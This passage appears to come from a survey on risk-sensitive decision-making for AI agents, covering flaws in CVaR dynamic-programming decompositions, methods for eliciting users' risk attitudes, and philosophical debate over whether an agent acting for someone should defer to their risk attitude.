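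In 2023, Jia Lin Hau and colleagues showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the optimality claim was false. In their counterexample, α is 0.5 and the process starts in one of two states with equal probability. One state pays 10. In the other, the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that wins 100 with probability 60% and loses 50 otherwise. The worst half of the results averages 0 with the sure option and −14 with the gamble. The true optimum is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

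The error comes from the order of moves, so a finer grid of risk levels would not remove it. Let z be the share of the bad tail that the opponent assigns to the state with the choice. The sure option is then worth 10 − 10z, and the gamble is worth 10 − 60z or 90z − 50, whichever is larger. An agent that has committed to the sure option faces z = 1 and gets 0. An agent that has committed to the gamble faces z = 0.4 and gets −14. The decomposition lets the agent choose after seeing z, so the opponent's best choice is z = 0.6, where both options are worth 4. No real policy can achieve this value, because the agent has to choose without seeing z.

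The formula is still correct for a fixed policy, so a designer can use it to evaluate a policy that depends only on the state. Methods that track the accumulated reward or the remaining target are also unaffected, because they never swap a maximum with a minimum. Hau and colleagues also prove that a similar decomposition finds the best policy for VaR. That decomposition maximises over the ways of splitting the risk level, so both steps are maximums and the planner can safely swap them.

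Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes*, explain that the dual decomposition can go wrong when its policy chooses different actions at different risk levels, and the levels needed to calculate that policy's true CVaR would lead it to other actions. The method can then overstate the policy's CVaR but never understate it, so a plan can look safer than it is. In an example with three actions, the method picks the most cautious one at α = 0.5, although a moderate one has a higher CVaR.

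Godbout and Durand also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a single policy that is optimal for every user. In the same example, the best plans for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state at an adjusted level of 0.5, but each requires a different action there, so a policy that depends only on the state and the current level can't be optimal for all three. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest. An agent with many users would then need a plan for each α, much as Bäuerle and Ott's method already requires.

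### Why expected utility avoids the reversal

An agent that maximises the expected utility of the total return scores its plan before the toss as

0.5 × u(100) + 0.5 × (expected utility of the option after tails).

The first term is the same for both plans, so the option that is better after tails is also better before the toss, as the independence axiom requires. A user with utility √x prefers the sure 40 both times, and a risk-neutral user prefers the gamble both times.

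CVaR violates independence, since adding the same chance of 100 to both options reverses their order. Buchak's theory can also violate it. Before the toss, a user with linear utility and r(p) = p² values the plan to gamble at 0.75² × 100 = 56.25 and the plan to take the 40 at 40 + 0.5² × 60 = 55. After tails, the user values the gamble at 25, which is less than the 40, so their preference also reverses.

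Replacing CVaR with a similar measure will not solve the problem. In *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, Shapiro and Li (2026) discuss coherent risk measures that depend only on the distribution of returns. A coherent measure gives at least as high a value to a plan that does at least as well in every outcome, rises by exactly the amount of any sure gain, scales with the stakes and never penalises diversification. Among the measures they discuss, only the expected value and the worst case give the same answer whether the planner applies them to the total return or nests them step by step. Exponential utility also gives the same answer both ways if returns are not discounted, but it is not coherent because it does not scale with the stakes.

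Bäuerle and Ott suggest fixing the target instead of α. The agent then minimises the expected shortfall from the remaining target at every step, which is equivalent to maximising an expected utility that falls by 1 for each unit of shortfall. A user who needs 100 gambles after tails, because the expected shortfall is 50 instead of 60. A user who needs 60 takes the 40, because the shortfall is 20 instead of 30, and neither user changes their mind. "How much do you need?" may also be easier to answer than "What share of the bad results should count?", although some users have no particular amount in mind.

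### Would a user endorse the reversal?

A user could reasonably defend taking the 40. Heads is no longer possible, and gambling now carries an even chance of ending up with nothing. Precommitment also makes the agent's choice depend on the size of a prize the user can no longer win, and the user may well question that. If heads had paid 20 instead of 100, the best plan at the start would have been to take the 40 after tails, which would have scored 20, against 10 for gambling.

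On the other hand, tails was one of the two outcomes the agent planned for. If the user accepted the gamble as part of a plan with a 75% chance of 100, they may see the urge to take the 40 as a loss of nerve and want the agent to keep to the plan. The agent has more reason to change the plan if the user learns something it left out, such as an unexpected bill, because the agent then has a new problem to solve.

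Time consistency does not settle which of these users is right. Shapiro and Li show that they can construct step-by-step risk measures that make almost any plan time-consistent, as long as no alternative is better in every case. In the coin example, the gamble does better if it wins and the sure 40 does better if it loses, so their construction works for both plans. Because the measures are tailored to the plan, its consistency under them is no evidence that the user would endorse it.

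The agent can ask the user before the toss what it should do if the coin lands on tails. If the user wants the 40, they do not judge plans by the worst half of the total return, so the agent should use another objective, such as nested CVaR or a suitable expected utility. If the user wants the gamble, the agent can tell them that the same measure will favour the 40 after tails, and ask whether they want to be able to change the plan then.

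## How can an agent find out a user's risk attitude?

A planner that uses exponential utility needs a value of β for its user, and one that uses CVaR needs a level α. The agent can ask the user questions to estimate this parameter, or infer it from what the user does. Economists and psychologists have tried both for decades, and their estimates depend a great deal on the method.

### Lists of gambles

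One of the most common methods is a list of choices between gambles. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave 212 people ten choices between a safer gamble, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. In the first choice, both gambles had a 10% chance of the higher payoff. This chance rose by 10 percentage points with each choice, reaching 100% in the last. As in the standard gamble, only the probabilities change.

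The safer gamble pays $0.16 more on average in the fourth row, and the riskier one pays $0.18 more in the fifth. A risk-neutral person therefore makes four safe choices and then switches to the riskier gamble. A person with utility √x makes six safe choices before switching. Economists often describe such people with the utility function x^(1−r)/(1−r), where r is the coefficient of relative risk aversion and the square root corresponds to r = 0.5. Six safe choices imply that r is between 0.41 and 0.68, so even consistent answers only narrow r to a range.

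Holt and Laury then drew one row at random and paid out the gamble the person had chosen. Most participants also filled in the list with all payoffs multiplied by 20. Some did this hypothetically, some for real money and some both ways.

| Payoffs | Risk-seeking (0–3 safe choices) | Risk-neutral (4) | Risk-averse (5 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, paid | 8% | 26% | 66% |
| 20 times higher, hypothetical | 15% | 29% | 56% |
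| 20 times higher, paid | 6% | 13% | 81% |

Raising the stakes made people more cautious only when the money was real. With payoffs 90 times higher, participants made an average of 7.2 safe choices for real money and 5.3 for hypothetical money. Six of the 18 people in that group chose the safer gamble in every row except the last, where the riskier one paid $346.50 for certain. When all 18 returned to the low payoffs, their average fell to 5.5, so practice with the list does not explain the increase. *Pay Few Subjects but Pay Them Well* cites several later experiments in which higher payoffs on the same list also increased risk aversion.

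An AI agent will rarely pay its user for answering test questions, so its questions will usually be hypothetical. Holt and Laury conclude that people typically underestimate how far they will go to avoid risk when the stakes are high and real. An agent that relies on hypothetical answers may therefore take more risk than its user would want.

The usual utility functions also don't correctly predict how choices change with the stakes. Exponential utility with a coefficient of 0.2 per dollar correctly predicts about five safe choices at the low payoffs, but it predicts nine when the payoffs are 20 times higher, and people made only six. The function with a constant r predicts the same number of safe choices at both levels, which is too few at the higher one. Holt and Laury fitted the results with a hybrid of the two functions, which needs two parameters.

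### Questions without gambles

An agent can also ask people how willing they are to take risks. A large German household survey asked about 22,000 adults to rate themselves from 0 (not at all willing) to 10 (very willing). The most common answer was 5, and about 7% chose 0. In *Individual risk attitudes*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009) tested whether such answers match people's choices. They asked 450 other adults the same question, then had them choose repeatedly between a 50% chance of €300 and a sure amount, with a one-in-seven chance that a choice would count for real money. People who rated themselves as more willing to take risks tended to require a larger sure amount to give up the gamble, even after the researchers controlled for gender, age, income and many other characteristics.

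A self-rating has no unit, though. If a user answers 3, the agent still doesn't know whether to take the sure 40 or the even chance of 100. Dohmen and colleagues offer a rough conversion, based on a hypothetical question about investing €100,000. For a person with no other wealth, an answer of 0 corresponds to an r of about 2.9, and each further point on the scale lowers r by about 0.38. Most of the r values they derive from the investment question lie between 1 and 10, whereas Holt and Laury's results centre on 0.3 to 0.5. The two studies used very different stakes, and only Dohmen and colleagues counted people's existing wealth. A designer who uses r from one kind of study in a planner built for the other would get the user's attitude badly wrong.

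Financial advisers often combine several kinds of question. In 1999, John Grable and Ruth Lytton published a 13-item questionnaire that many researchers still use. In one item, the client imagines being on a game show and chooses between $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 and a 5% chance of $100,000. Others ask how a friend would describe the client, or how comfortable the client is with investing in stocks. Riskier answers earn more points, which the adviser adds up. Using many items reduces the effect of a careless answer, but the total mixes the client's attitude to risk with their experience of investing, so two clients with the same total may want different portfolios.

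If the interface is a language model, users could also give instructions in ordinary words, but this only helps if they know their own risk attitude and can describe it. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an agent might also pick up clues from conversation, for example if a user keeps asking about the worst case, but they know of no research on how risk attitudes show up in everyday language.

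### How well the methods agree

If all these methods measured the same thing, a person who seemed cautious on one would usually seem cautious on the others. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures from more than 579,000 people. Reliability here is the share of the differences between people that is not due to random error.

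| Kind of measure | Average reliability | Average correlation with others of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency of risky activities | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Choices in gambles and similar tasks | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The average correlation between different kinds of measure was about 0.1 or less. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives 0.5 as the usual minimum correlation between two measures of the same trait, and 0.8 as good evidence that a measure gives stable results over time. By that standard, no kind of measure in the table is good enough on its own. If the errors in repeated measurements are independent, an agent could reach 0.8 by averaging three self-ratings, but it would need about twelve gambling tasks.

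More measurements would not make the different kinds of measure agree, however. Bagaïni and colleagues found that the reliability of the measures explained less than 1% of the variation in how well they agreed with one another. Paying people real money based on their choices does not make the measures agree either. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults 39 measures in a day. Seven of the eight gambling and decision tasks paid money, but results from these tasks correlated on average only 0.06 with self-ratings and 0.08 with one another.

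Frey and colleagues found a general factor behind the self-ratings and the reports of risky activities. It was stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between two sessions six months apart, but it explained little or nothing of what people did in the tasks. One possible reason is that people answer a self-rating by remembering typical situations from their own lives, whereas each task presents its odds and payoffs differently and may prompt a different way of choosing.

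### Should agents avoid hypothetical gambles?

Clatterbuck and colleagues advise developers not to rely on hypothetical gambles. They think actual behaviour and general self-reports are better sources. Dohmen and colleagues' survey supports their view of self-reports. The general self-rating predicted whether people held stocks, played sports, worked for themselves and smoked. The hypothetical investment question predicted stockholding but not self-employment or smoking.

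*Do measures of risk attitude in the laboratory predict behavior under risk* (Charness, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) reports a less favourable result from 1,122 members of a Dutch survey panel. Each person completed one of five measures, four with real payoffs and one a self-rating. Most measures predicted choices in artificial investment and mortgage tasks, and the simpler ones did better than the most complex. But none was related to real decisions such as how much people saved, whether they chose a higher deductible on their health insurance or whether they were self-employed.

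The Dutch study was probably too small to show whether self-ratings predict real risk-taking. Only 250 people rated themselves, and the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, above 5 or not. In Frey and colleagues' data, the average correlation between self-ratings and real risky activities was 0.13, which a study of 250 people would detect only about half the time. Even if that correlation is real, it accounts for less than 2% of the differences between people, so an agent can learn very little from a single self-rating about what a particular user will do.

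Some behaviour is better evidence of a user's risk attitude than other behaviour. Bagaïni and colleagues give reliabilities ranging from 0.91 for reports of smoking to 0.18 for reports of risky behaviour in ethical matters. They also point out that such reports reflect opportunity and addiction as well as an appetite for risk, since someone without a car cannot drive recklessly. For an investing agent, the user's trading history is better evidence because it records the same kind of decision. But Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that the agent may infer too much from it. If the user bought one fund without looking at any others, the purchase is not evidence that they preferred it to the others.

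A self-rating seems like the right place to start, because it is easy to collect, fairly stable, and gives the agent a rough idea of whether a user is more cautious than most. The agent still has to ask about trade-offs, because it needs to know how much the user would give up for certainty. Clatterbuck and colleagues give a good example. One itinerary has a long layover and a 40% chance of taking 14 hours; otherwise it takes 16. Another has a short layover and a 40% chance of taking 8 hours; otherwise it takes 20. Both take 15.2 hours on average, so a risk-neutral traveller who cares only about the hours has no preference. The agent can vary the times until the user switches from one itinerary to the other.

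In one proposal, the agent asks users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, assigns them to one of five profiles, and then adjusts to what it observes. For an international flight, a traveller who answers 0 or 1 gets to the airport six hours early, one who answers 5 gets there three hours early, and one who answers 9 or 10 gets there one hour early. The starting profile assumes that everyone minds waiting, and missing the flight, to the same degree. It therefore sends a cautious user to the airport six hours early even if they can change their ticket for free and have little reason to wait that long.

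Agents could also start from the average risk attitude of people like the user. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss the risk of stereotyping, but designers also have to get the averages right. Clatterbuck and colleagues write that tall people and people with highly educated parents tend to be more risk-averse, while Dohmen and colleagues found the opposite. Using the wrong average would move the agent away from the user's likely attitude.

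### What a single choice reveals

Suppose an agent knows that its user has exponential utility and sees them take the sure 40 over the even chance of 100. The user would be indifferent at a β of about 0.0082, so the agent learns only that β is higher than that. It could be 0.01 or 10. Watching the user repeat the choice a hundred times does not narrow the range.

If the user would take the gamble over a sure 30, their certainty equivalent is between 30 and 40, and β is between about 0.0082 and 0.018. To learn quickly, an agent should therefore ask about sure amounts close to where it expects the user to switch between the gamble and the sure amount. But people find these questions the hardest to answer consistently.

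Random variation in the answers makes β harder to identify. Beyond some level of risk aversion, a model that puts expected utilities into the Bradley–Terry formula may predict that a more risk-averse person takes the risky option more often (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2018).

The choice between a sure 40 and the gamble shows the effect. Let utility be (1 − e^(−βx))/β, and let D be the expected utility of the 40 minus that of the gamble. If the user's choices are noisy, so that they take the 40 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−D/5)), the model predicts the following.

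| β | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Probability of taking the sure 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0082 | 40 | 50% |
| 0.0165 | 31 | 72% |
| 0.0375 | 18 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 55% |

A user who chooses the 40 over the gamble in 72% of trials might value the gamble at 31 or at 7, because the difference in utility between the two options shrinks again at high values of β.

Apesteguia and Ballester recommend letting the risk attitude itself vary from one choice to the next. The probability of taking the 40 is then the probability that the user's β is above 0.0082 at that moment. If the user becomes more cautious in general, this probability can only rise. Buchanan and Foster avoid the problem by using a score that changes linearly with the risk parameter. Under the mean-variance objective, for example, the advantage of the sure 40 is 2,500c − 10, which keeps growing with c. But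 this objective also has defects, such as leading an agent to turn down a free chance of winning 100.

### Learning from what the user does

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. Most methods assume that the person maximises expected return. If a user takes the slow train to Berlin, such a method infers that the last part of the party is worth more than 50 to them, on a scale where the whole party is worth 100. Suppose the agent must later choose, with no risk either way, between taking the user to the whole of one party and taking them to the last part of two others. It would choose the last part of two parties, although the user values each of those at only 40.

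In 2017, Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues developed a method that infers both a person's attitude to risk and how bad they consider different outcomes. It assumes that the person uses a coherent risk measure, such as CVaR. Every such measure equals the worst average over some set of possible probabilities, and the method estimates this set. For example, a user who takes a sure 40 over a gamble that pays 100 or nothing must be allowing for a chance of winning below 40%, while a user who takes the gamble is not. Each further choice adds another constraint on the set. In a test with ten people playing a simulated driving game, the method reproduced driving styles from highly risk-averse to risk-neutral and described the players' behaviour more accurately than a risk-neutral model.

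A coherent risk measure scales with the stakes, so on its own it cannot represent people who become more cautious as the amounts grow, as Holt and Laury's participants did. In 2024, Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli proposed a method that can represent such people. It assumes the rewards in an MDP are known and infers a utility function over the total return.

They found that demonstrations usually leave part of the utility function undetermined. In the Berlin trip, choosing the slow train shows only that, if a return of 0 has no utility, a return of 40 has more than half the utility of a return of 100. The square root function satisfies this condition, as do countless others. The agent can rule out more of them by observing the user on trips with different odds and returns. It should also keep track of what the user has already collected. Otherwise, a user with utility √x will look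 inconsistent, because they gamble only after a win.

Developers of language models and robots more often use preference-based reinforcement learning, in which people compare examples of behaviour and the system learns a reward from their answers. In *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023) designed tests, set in simple grid worlds, of whether such a system acts in line with its user's risk attitude. They applied the tests to a well-known method that Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017. They note, among other shortcomings, that the answers may contain no information about risk because of how the system asks for them, and that the learning algorithm does not explicitly take risk into account.

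The first problem arises if the system shows people recordings of finished train journeys. Each recording shows a sure outcome, so Ines and Omar would again give identical answers. The system would need to present the choice before anyone knows how it turns out, for instance as two sets of ten journeys. For the same reason, Clatterbuck and colleagues' suggested question, "How satisfied were you with that trade?", may mostly measure whether the trade made money.

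### Robo-advisers and when to ask again

A robo-adviser, which manages people's investments automatically, can learn more about a user's risk attitude from one choice than an agent that books trains can. An investor chooses how much to put into stocks, and that amount can give an estimate of their risk aversion, while a yes-or-no choice gives only a bound. Suppose stocks earn on average m more than a safe asset, with variance v. An investor who maximises mean return minus c times variance, where c measures their risk aversion, puts the share m/(2cv) of their money into stocks. If m is 5%, v is 0.04 and the investor chooses 60% stocks, then c is about 1.04.

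This calculation assumes that the investor expects the same returns as the adviser. If the investor expects stocks to earn only 3% more than the safe asset, the same portfolio implies a c of about 0.63, so they are much less risk-averse than the adviser believes. An agent can distinguish the investor's risk aversion from their expectations by asking what returns they expect, or by observing their choices when market conditions change.

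Humoud Alsabah, Agostino Capponi and colleagues designed a robo-adviser that learns in this second way. It can ask the investor to choose a portfolio, which takes the investor time and effort, or it can trade on its existing estimate of their risk aversion, which may be out of date. Their algorithm balances the two, and they prove that its results approach those of an adviser who knew the investor's risk attitude from the start. The robo-adviser may also do better than the investor would alone, because it corrects for mistakes in the investor's choices, but this depends on being able to tell mistakes from preferences.

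In later work, Capponi, Sveinn Ólafsson and Thaleia Zariphopoulou studied clients whose risk attitude changes over time, partly in response to the market. An adviser that often asks clients about their attitude has up-to-date information, but it also picks up passing reactions to recent gains and losses. Asking rarely avoids some of these biases but may miss a real change, such as a new family or a lost job. The best frequency depends on how quickly a client's circumstances change and how strongly they react to the news. An agent could also ask at fixed dates and after events in the user's life, and avoid asking just after a large gain or loss.

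### Which attitude is the user's?

The German survey asked people to rate their willingness to take risks in general and in driving, money, sport, health and careers. The ratings for the five specific areas had correlations of about 0.5 with one another, and a single component explained about 60% of the variation in all six ratings. People reported being least willing to take risks with money, and more willing in general than in any specific area. An agent that used the general rating for investments would therefore tend to take too much risk. The rating for a specific area also predicted behaviour in that area best. A person one standard deviation more willing to take financial risks was 34% more likely to live in a household that owned stocks.

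These results support learning a separate attitude for each kind of decision, as Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend, with the general rating as a first guess. However, Dohmen and colleagues note that a low rating may reflect how dangerous a person thinks an activity is, rather than their attitude to risk. If a user avoids flying because they greatly overestimate the chance of a crash, an agent that plans with the correct probabilities should not copy their caution.

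Moods are harder to separate from attitudes. Charness and colleagues mention Hans Binswanger's experiment with Indian farmers, in which luck in earlier coin flips was the factor most consistently related to the farmers' measured attitude. Holt and Laury did not find this. In their experiment, 21 of the people who had just won $77 made as many safe choices on the next list as on the first, 11 made more and 14 made fewer. An agent can't assume that a recent win has changed its user's attitude, but it has some reason to check an answer given right after a win.

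Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish between a user's stated preferences, the preferences revealed by their actions, and the deep preferences that would best serve their values. They set deep preferences aside because these are the hardest to find out. When stated and revealed preferences conflict, neither is always the better guide. Someone who says they want a cautious portfolio but keeps buying volatile shares may have misjudged themselves, or they may want an agent because they know they trade badly. The agent could show the user what they said and what they did at the stakes it is about to plan for, and ask which to follow.

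## Should the agent adopt the user's own risk attitude?

An agent that has worked out its user's risk attitude still has to decide whether to use it. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma discusses this question using the earlier medical choice between losing 2 years of life for certain (Treatment 1) and a 10% chance of losing 18 (Treatment 2). The average loss under Treatment 2 is slightly smaller, at 1.8 years, but for a patient who values every year equally and has the risk function r(p) = p², Treatment 2 is as bad as losing 3.4 years for certain.

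Now suppose someone else has to choose, such as a doctor, a relative or an AI agent. They know the patient's risk attitude, and they agree with the patient about how good and how likely the outcomes are. Thoma distinguishes three views of what they should do:

- **Deferential.** They should use the patient's own attitude, so a risk-averse patient gets Treatment 1.
- **Permissive.** They may use any attitude that a rational person could have, including their own, so either treatment is acceptable.
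- **Required.** They must use one particular attitude, whatever their own or the patient's may be. If that attitude is risk neutrality, every patient gets Treatment 2.

Suppose an agent must choose between a sure 40 and a 50% chance of 100. Kate's certainty equivalent for the gamble is 30, so a deferential agent takes the sure 40 for her. For a user whose certainty equivalent is 45, it takes the gamble. On the required view, the agent chooses the same option for both users.

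Designers often commit to one of these views without discussing it. An agent that maximises expected von Neumann–Morgenstern utility defers to the user, while one that maximises the average rating of sure outcomes follows the required view and takes risk neutrality as the standard.

### Arguments for deference

Some early trials of HIV cures offer participants a small chance of benefit and a larger chance of harm. Buchak (2016), in *Why high-risk, non-expected-utility-maximizing gambles can be rational and beneficial*, asks whether researchers may let people join such trials. Suppose that, compared with staying out, a trial offers a 10% chance of a gain worth 6 and a 90% chance of a loss worth 1. Its expected value is −0.3. Some people give the best outcomes more weight than their probability. In one of Buchak's examples, such a person gives the best tenth of outcomes a weight of 0.2, so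 the trial is worth −1 + 0.2 × 7 = 0.4 to them and they join. A cautious person might give the best tenth a weight of only 0.01. They would refuse even if the gain were worth 15, although the trial's expected value would then be positive.

If both people are rational, researchers cannot justify a rule against trials with a negative expected value by claiming that no rational person would join one. Buchak concludes that researchers should defer to participants' considered preferences, as long as the underlying risk attitudes are reasonable. They still have to check why someone wants to join. A participant may value helping research whatever the result, or may greatly overestimate the chance of a cure, which is a mistake researchers should correct.

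So far, the argument shows only that taking the risk can be rational. To show that an agent should take it for someone else, Buchak also needs the claim, as Thoma summarises it, that a person's risk attitude helps determine which gambles are in their interest. On this view, Treatment 1 is better for a risk-averse patient and Treatment 2 for a risk-neutral one, even if both value the years in the same way. An agent whose job is to serve the user's interests must then defer to the user's risk attitude.

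Buchak's later work with Jacob Nebel makes this argument harder to defend. On their account, if reasonable risk attitudes lead to different rankings of two gambles for a person, there is no fact about which gamble is better for them, whatever their own attitude. An agent could then choose either treatment without acting against the patient's interests, and deference would need a different justification.

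Another argument comes from medical ethics, where doctors generally accept that patients should decide how good or bad the possible results of a treatment are. In *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, Makins (2023) argues that doctors should defer to patients' attitudes to risk for the same reasons. In the paper's example, a doctor doesn't know whether a patient has a mostly harmless condition or a severe, disabling disease. The available treatment cures the disease but always has unpleasant side effects. As in the choice between the slow train and the fast one, treating the patient guarantees a middling result, while withholding treatment leads to either the best result or the worst.

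One reason to defer to a patient's risk attitude is to respect their autonomy. Doctors who decide for a patient can do this by trying to choose as the patient would have, which depends on the patient's risk attitude as well as their values. For the same reason, advance directives, in which people record what treatment they want if they can no longer decide, carry legal weight even when their instructions seem unwise.

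The other reason is the patient's well-being. Some philosophers think well-being consists in having one's preferences satisfied. Others think preferences are only good evidence of what benefits a person, since people usually know best what is good for them. Makins sees no reason, on either view, to count preferences about outcomes but ignore preferences about risk.

British courts have also considered patients' attitudes. Doctors must tell patients about material risks, and *Ten years on*, a guide to the case law, explains that a risk can be immaterial to a particular patient who is willing to run it. For example, a mother may value a vaginal birth so highly that she accepts the risks to herself and her baby. But these cases concern what a doctor must disclose, so they only indirectly support a duty to choose as the patient would.

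Zhou (2026), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, considers uses of AI in medical treatment and goes further than Makins, concluding that deference is the only appropriate response when the decision-maker knows the patient's attitude. Makins leaves open whether doctors should defer to an attitude that produces irrational preferences, which is how some theorists see the Allais choices. People have a right to make irrational choices about their own health, but it doesn't follow that someone else has to make those choices for them.

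### Arguments for choosing differently

*Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects* (Bovens, 2014) defends a social planner, whose policies affect many people, in choosing more cautiously for them than they would choose for themselves. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve had argued that the planner has a strong reason to follow the judgment of those affected, provided that their judgment is rational and well informed.

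Suppose a policy gives someone an equal chance of a utility of 16 or 4. These utilities already include the person's own risk attitude, so to them the policy is as good as a sure 10. Bovens adds a second layer of caution, which represents the planner's attitude. With a moderate amount of it, the planner values the policy at

(0.5 × √16 + 0.5 × √4)² = 9.

If the planner could give the person a sure 9.5 instead, they would do so, although the person would prefer the gamble.

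Bovens's reason is that good people find it harder to live with a bad result when they have gambled for someone else than when they have gambled for themselves, because they can accept their own loss as the result of their own decision. A planner may therefore refuse to let other people's losses "happen on my watch". Many doctors seem to share this reluctance. Nebout, Cavillon and Ventelou (2018), in *Comparing GPs' risk attitudes for their own health and for their patients'*, found that French general practitioners were less willing to take risks with their patients' health than with their own.

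Bovens claims only that extra caution is permissible. Thoma doubts that the argument supports even this. If the planner's distress matters, it is a harm to the planner and should be counted among the outcomes, but then the planner is no longer choosing purely on the other person's behalf. For the argument to work, the distress would have to be a sign that the planner may choose the risk attitude. But then it is unclear why the planner may only be more cautious than the person affected, and never bolder. A planner working with very poor people might, for example, defend a bolder choice by saying that they could not bear to deny someone their only chance of a decent life.

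The argument is weaker still for an AI agent, because a designer has no good reason to assume that the agent would feel distress at a loss. The developers might feel distress, and they may have other reasons to limit the risks their product takes. But if the agent limited risks for those reasons, it would be using the developers' risk attitude, and users would need to know that.

Thoma credits Ittay Nissan-Rozen with another objection to deference. People generally want a delegate to pursue their goals, but they may not want the delegate to share their attitude to risk. An investor who panics and sells whenever prices fall may want an adviser who won't. This objection applies to an agent that copies how users choose for themselves, but it doesn't justify ignoring what they want, since an agent that is bold at a cautious user's request is still deferring to that user.

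### Attitudes the user does not endorse

Makins raises a similar problem with two patients. One always takes the safe option but dislikes this about themselves, because it has kept them from benefits they wanted. The other habitually takes risks but thinks this is foolish. It seems wrong for a doctor to copy either patient's approach to risk, so Makins argues that doctors should defer to the risk attitude a patient endorses on reflection. Similarly, if someone trying to quit smoking craves a cigarette, a friend who respects their autonomy and cares about their well-being would give more weight to their wish to be rid of the craving.

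This version also removes an obstacle to the original argument, which is that a rule of following patients' desires does not cover risk attitudes if they are not desires. The rule still covers desires people have about their risk attitudes, such as wanting to be less timid.

*Higher-order desires, risk attitudes and respect for autonomy*, one of several replies to the proposal, separates people who endorse their present risk attitude from people who would like a different one. It accepts deference to the first group but leaves more doubt about the second. That doubt is reasonable, because someone who wishes they were braver may still be terrified by a risky operation, and a doctor who orders it has made a choice that the patient, as they are now, would refuse.

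Debrabander's reply, *On the elusiveness of higher-order risk attitudes* (2023), is about how doctors could find out what these attitudes are. Makins points out that other professions already measure people's risk attitudes and expects that doctors could too. But gambles, self-ratings and reports of risky behaviour give results that barely agree about the attitude people have. The attitude they would like to have is harder to measure, because their behaviour shows only how they choose now. Other critics object that many people have never thought about their risk attitude, so a doctor who counts only endorsed attitudes will seldom find one to respect. They also ask why a doctor should stop at the attitude a patient wants to have, since a patient who wants to be braver could have doubts about that wish too.

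In *Defending deference*, a response to critics, Makins acknowledges that putting the view into practice requires knowing what people endorse, which can be difficult. But if we ignore what people endorse and simply satisfy whatever preferences they happen to have, we will sometimes satisfy preferences that are obviously bad for them.

In a modest version of the proposal, an AI agent could ask a user, before choosing for them, whether they want it to be as cautious as they usually are, more cautious or less. If they have no opinion, their usual attitude is the best available guide. If they want it to be bolder, the agent can explain what that would mean for a particular decision. Kate, for example, should know that a bolder agent will leave her with nothing half the time.

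### Is a risk attitude a means or an end?

Thoma argues that the case for deference depends mainly on what kind of attitude a risk attitude is. For Buchak, a person's utilities include everything they ultimately care about, and the risk function represents their strategy for getting it. For example, one person might prefer a guarantee of something moderately good, while another might prefer a chance of something excellent. In the theories of Stefánsson and Bradley and of Weirich, people also care about the chances or the riskiness themselves, so a gamble can be bad for someone however it turns out.

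The usual reasons for following people's values clearly apply when people value safety in itself. It is less clear that all of those reasons apply when caution is only a strategy. Still, an agent that picks Treatment 2 for a risk-averse patient is trying to save as many years of the patient's life as it can, using a method that a reasonable person could use. This does not seem to go against the patient's good.

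| Reason to defer | If the user values safety in itself | If caution is only a strategy |
|---|---|---|
| The user's good | Applies | Probably does not apply |
| The user's autonomy | Applies | Depends on how much the strategy matters to the user |

Thoma compares a strategy that doesn't matter to the habit of always taking the left-hand one of two identical lettuces. Someone shopping for this person wouldn't have to do the same. Makins agrees that doctors need not copy whether their patients decide by listing pros and cons or by following their instincts. A risk attitude may matter more. It could be part of someone's character or, as Buchak and a co-author have suggested, something like a resolution about how to weigh good and bad possibilities. But Thoma points out that while people have reason to keep their own resolutions, it is unclear whether someone acting for them also has reason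 to follow those resolutions.

Clatterbuck and colleagues test the two accounts with the example of a financial adviser. A fairly risk-averse client finds out that the adviser put their retirement savings into an extremely risky bet, which could have lost everything. The bet won, and the client has slightly more money than they would have had with a safer investment. If the client cares only about money and is cautious only as a way of getting it, they have lost nothing they value. If they also object to the risk itself, the adviser has deprived them of something even though the bet paid off.

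Most people would be angry with this adviser, but their anger doesn't show which account is right. The adviser acted without consent, which can wrong a client without making them worse off. The bet was also so extreme that the permissive view would probably rule it out too.

A fairer test is an agent with a reasonable attitude that Kate doesn't share. Suppose it takes the gamble for her instead of the sure 40. If it wins, she gets 100, and on the strategy account she has no complaint. If it loses, she gets nothing, but the account still implies that the agent pursued her goals acceptably. Kate would probably be unconvinced, since she would have taken the 40. She could make the same complaint after a win, because she objects to how the agent chose. The agent also has to choose before it knows the result, so it can't rely on a win to excuse the gamble.

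Sometimes the reason for a user's caution determines what the agent should do. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe Pat, who dislikes waiting at airports as much as Matt does and dislikes missing flights as much as he does. Pat arrives three hours early, while Matt arrives one hour early. If Pat does this to avoid worry, an agent that gets her there one hour early makes her worse off even if she catches the plane. But if the agent must choose between two connections while she is asleep, and she will learn about the risk only afterwards, there is no worry to avoid, so the agent would need some other reason to copy her caution.

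Thoma thinks both kinds of attitude may influence people's choices and are hard to tell apart in practice. This gives the agent a reason to defer to the user when in doubt. If it follows a preference that was only a strategy, the user still gets the option they would have chosen. Kate, for example, ends up with 10 less on average, which she was willing to accept. But overriding something the user values in itself harms them. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that overriding a strategy can also be paternalistic, although they expect stronger reasons to outweigh this sometimes.

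### How people want a car to drive

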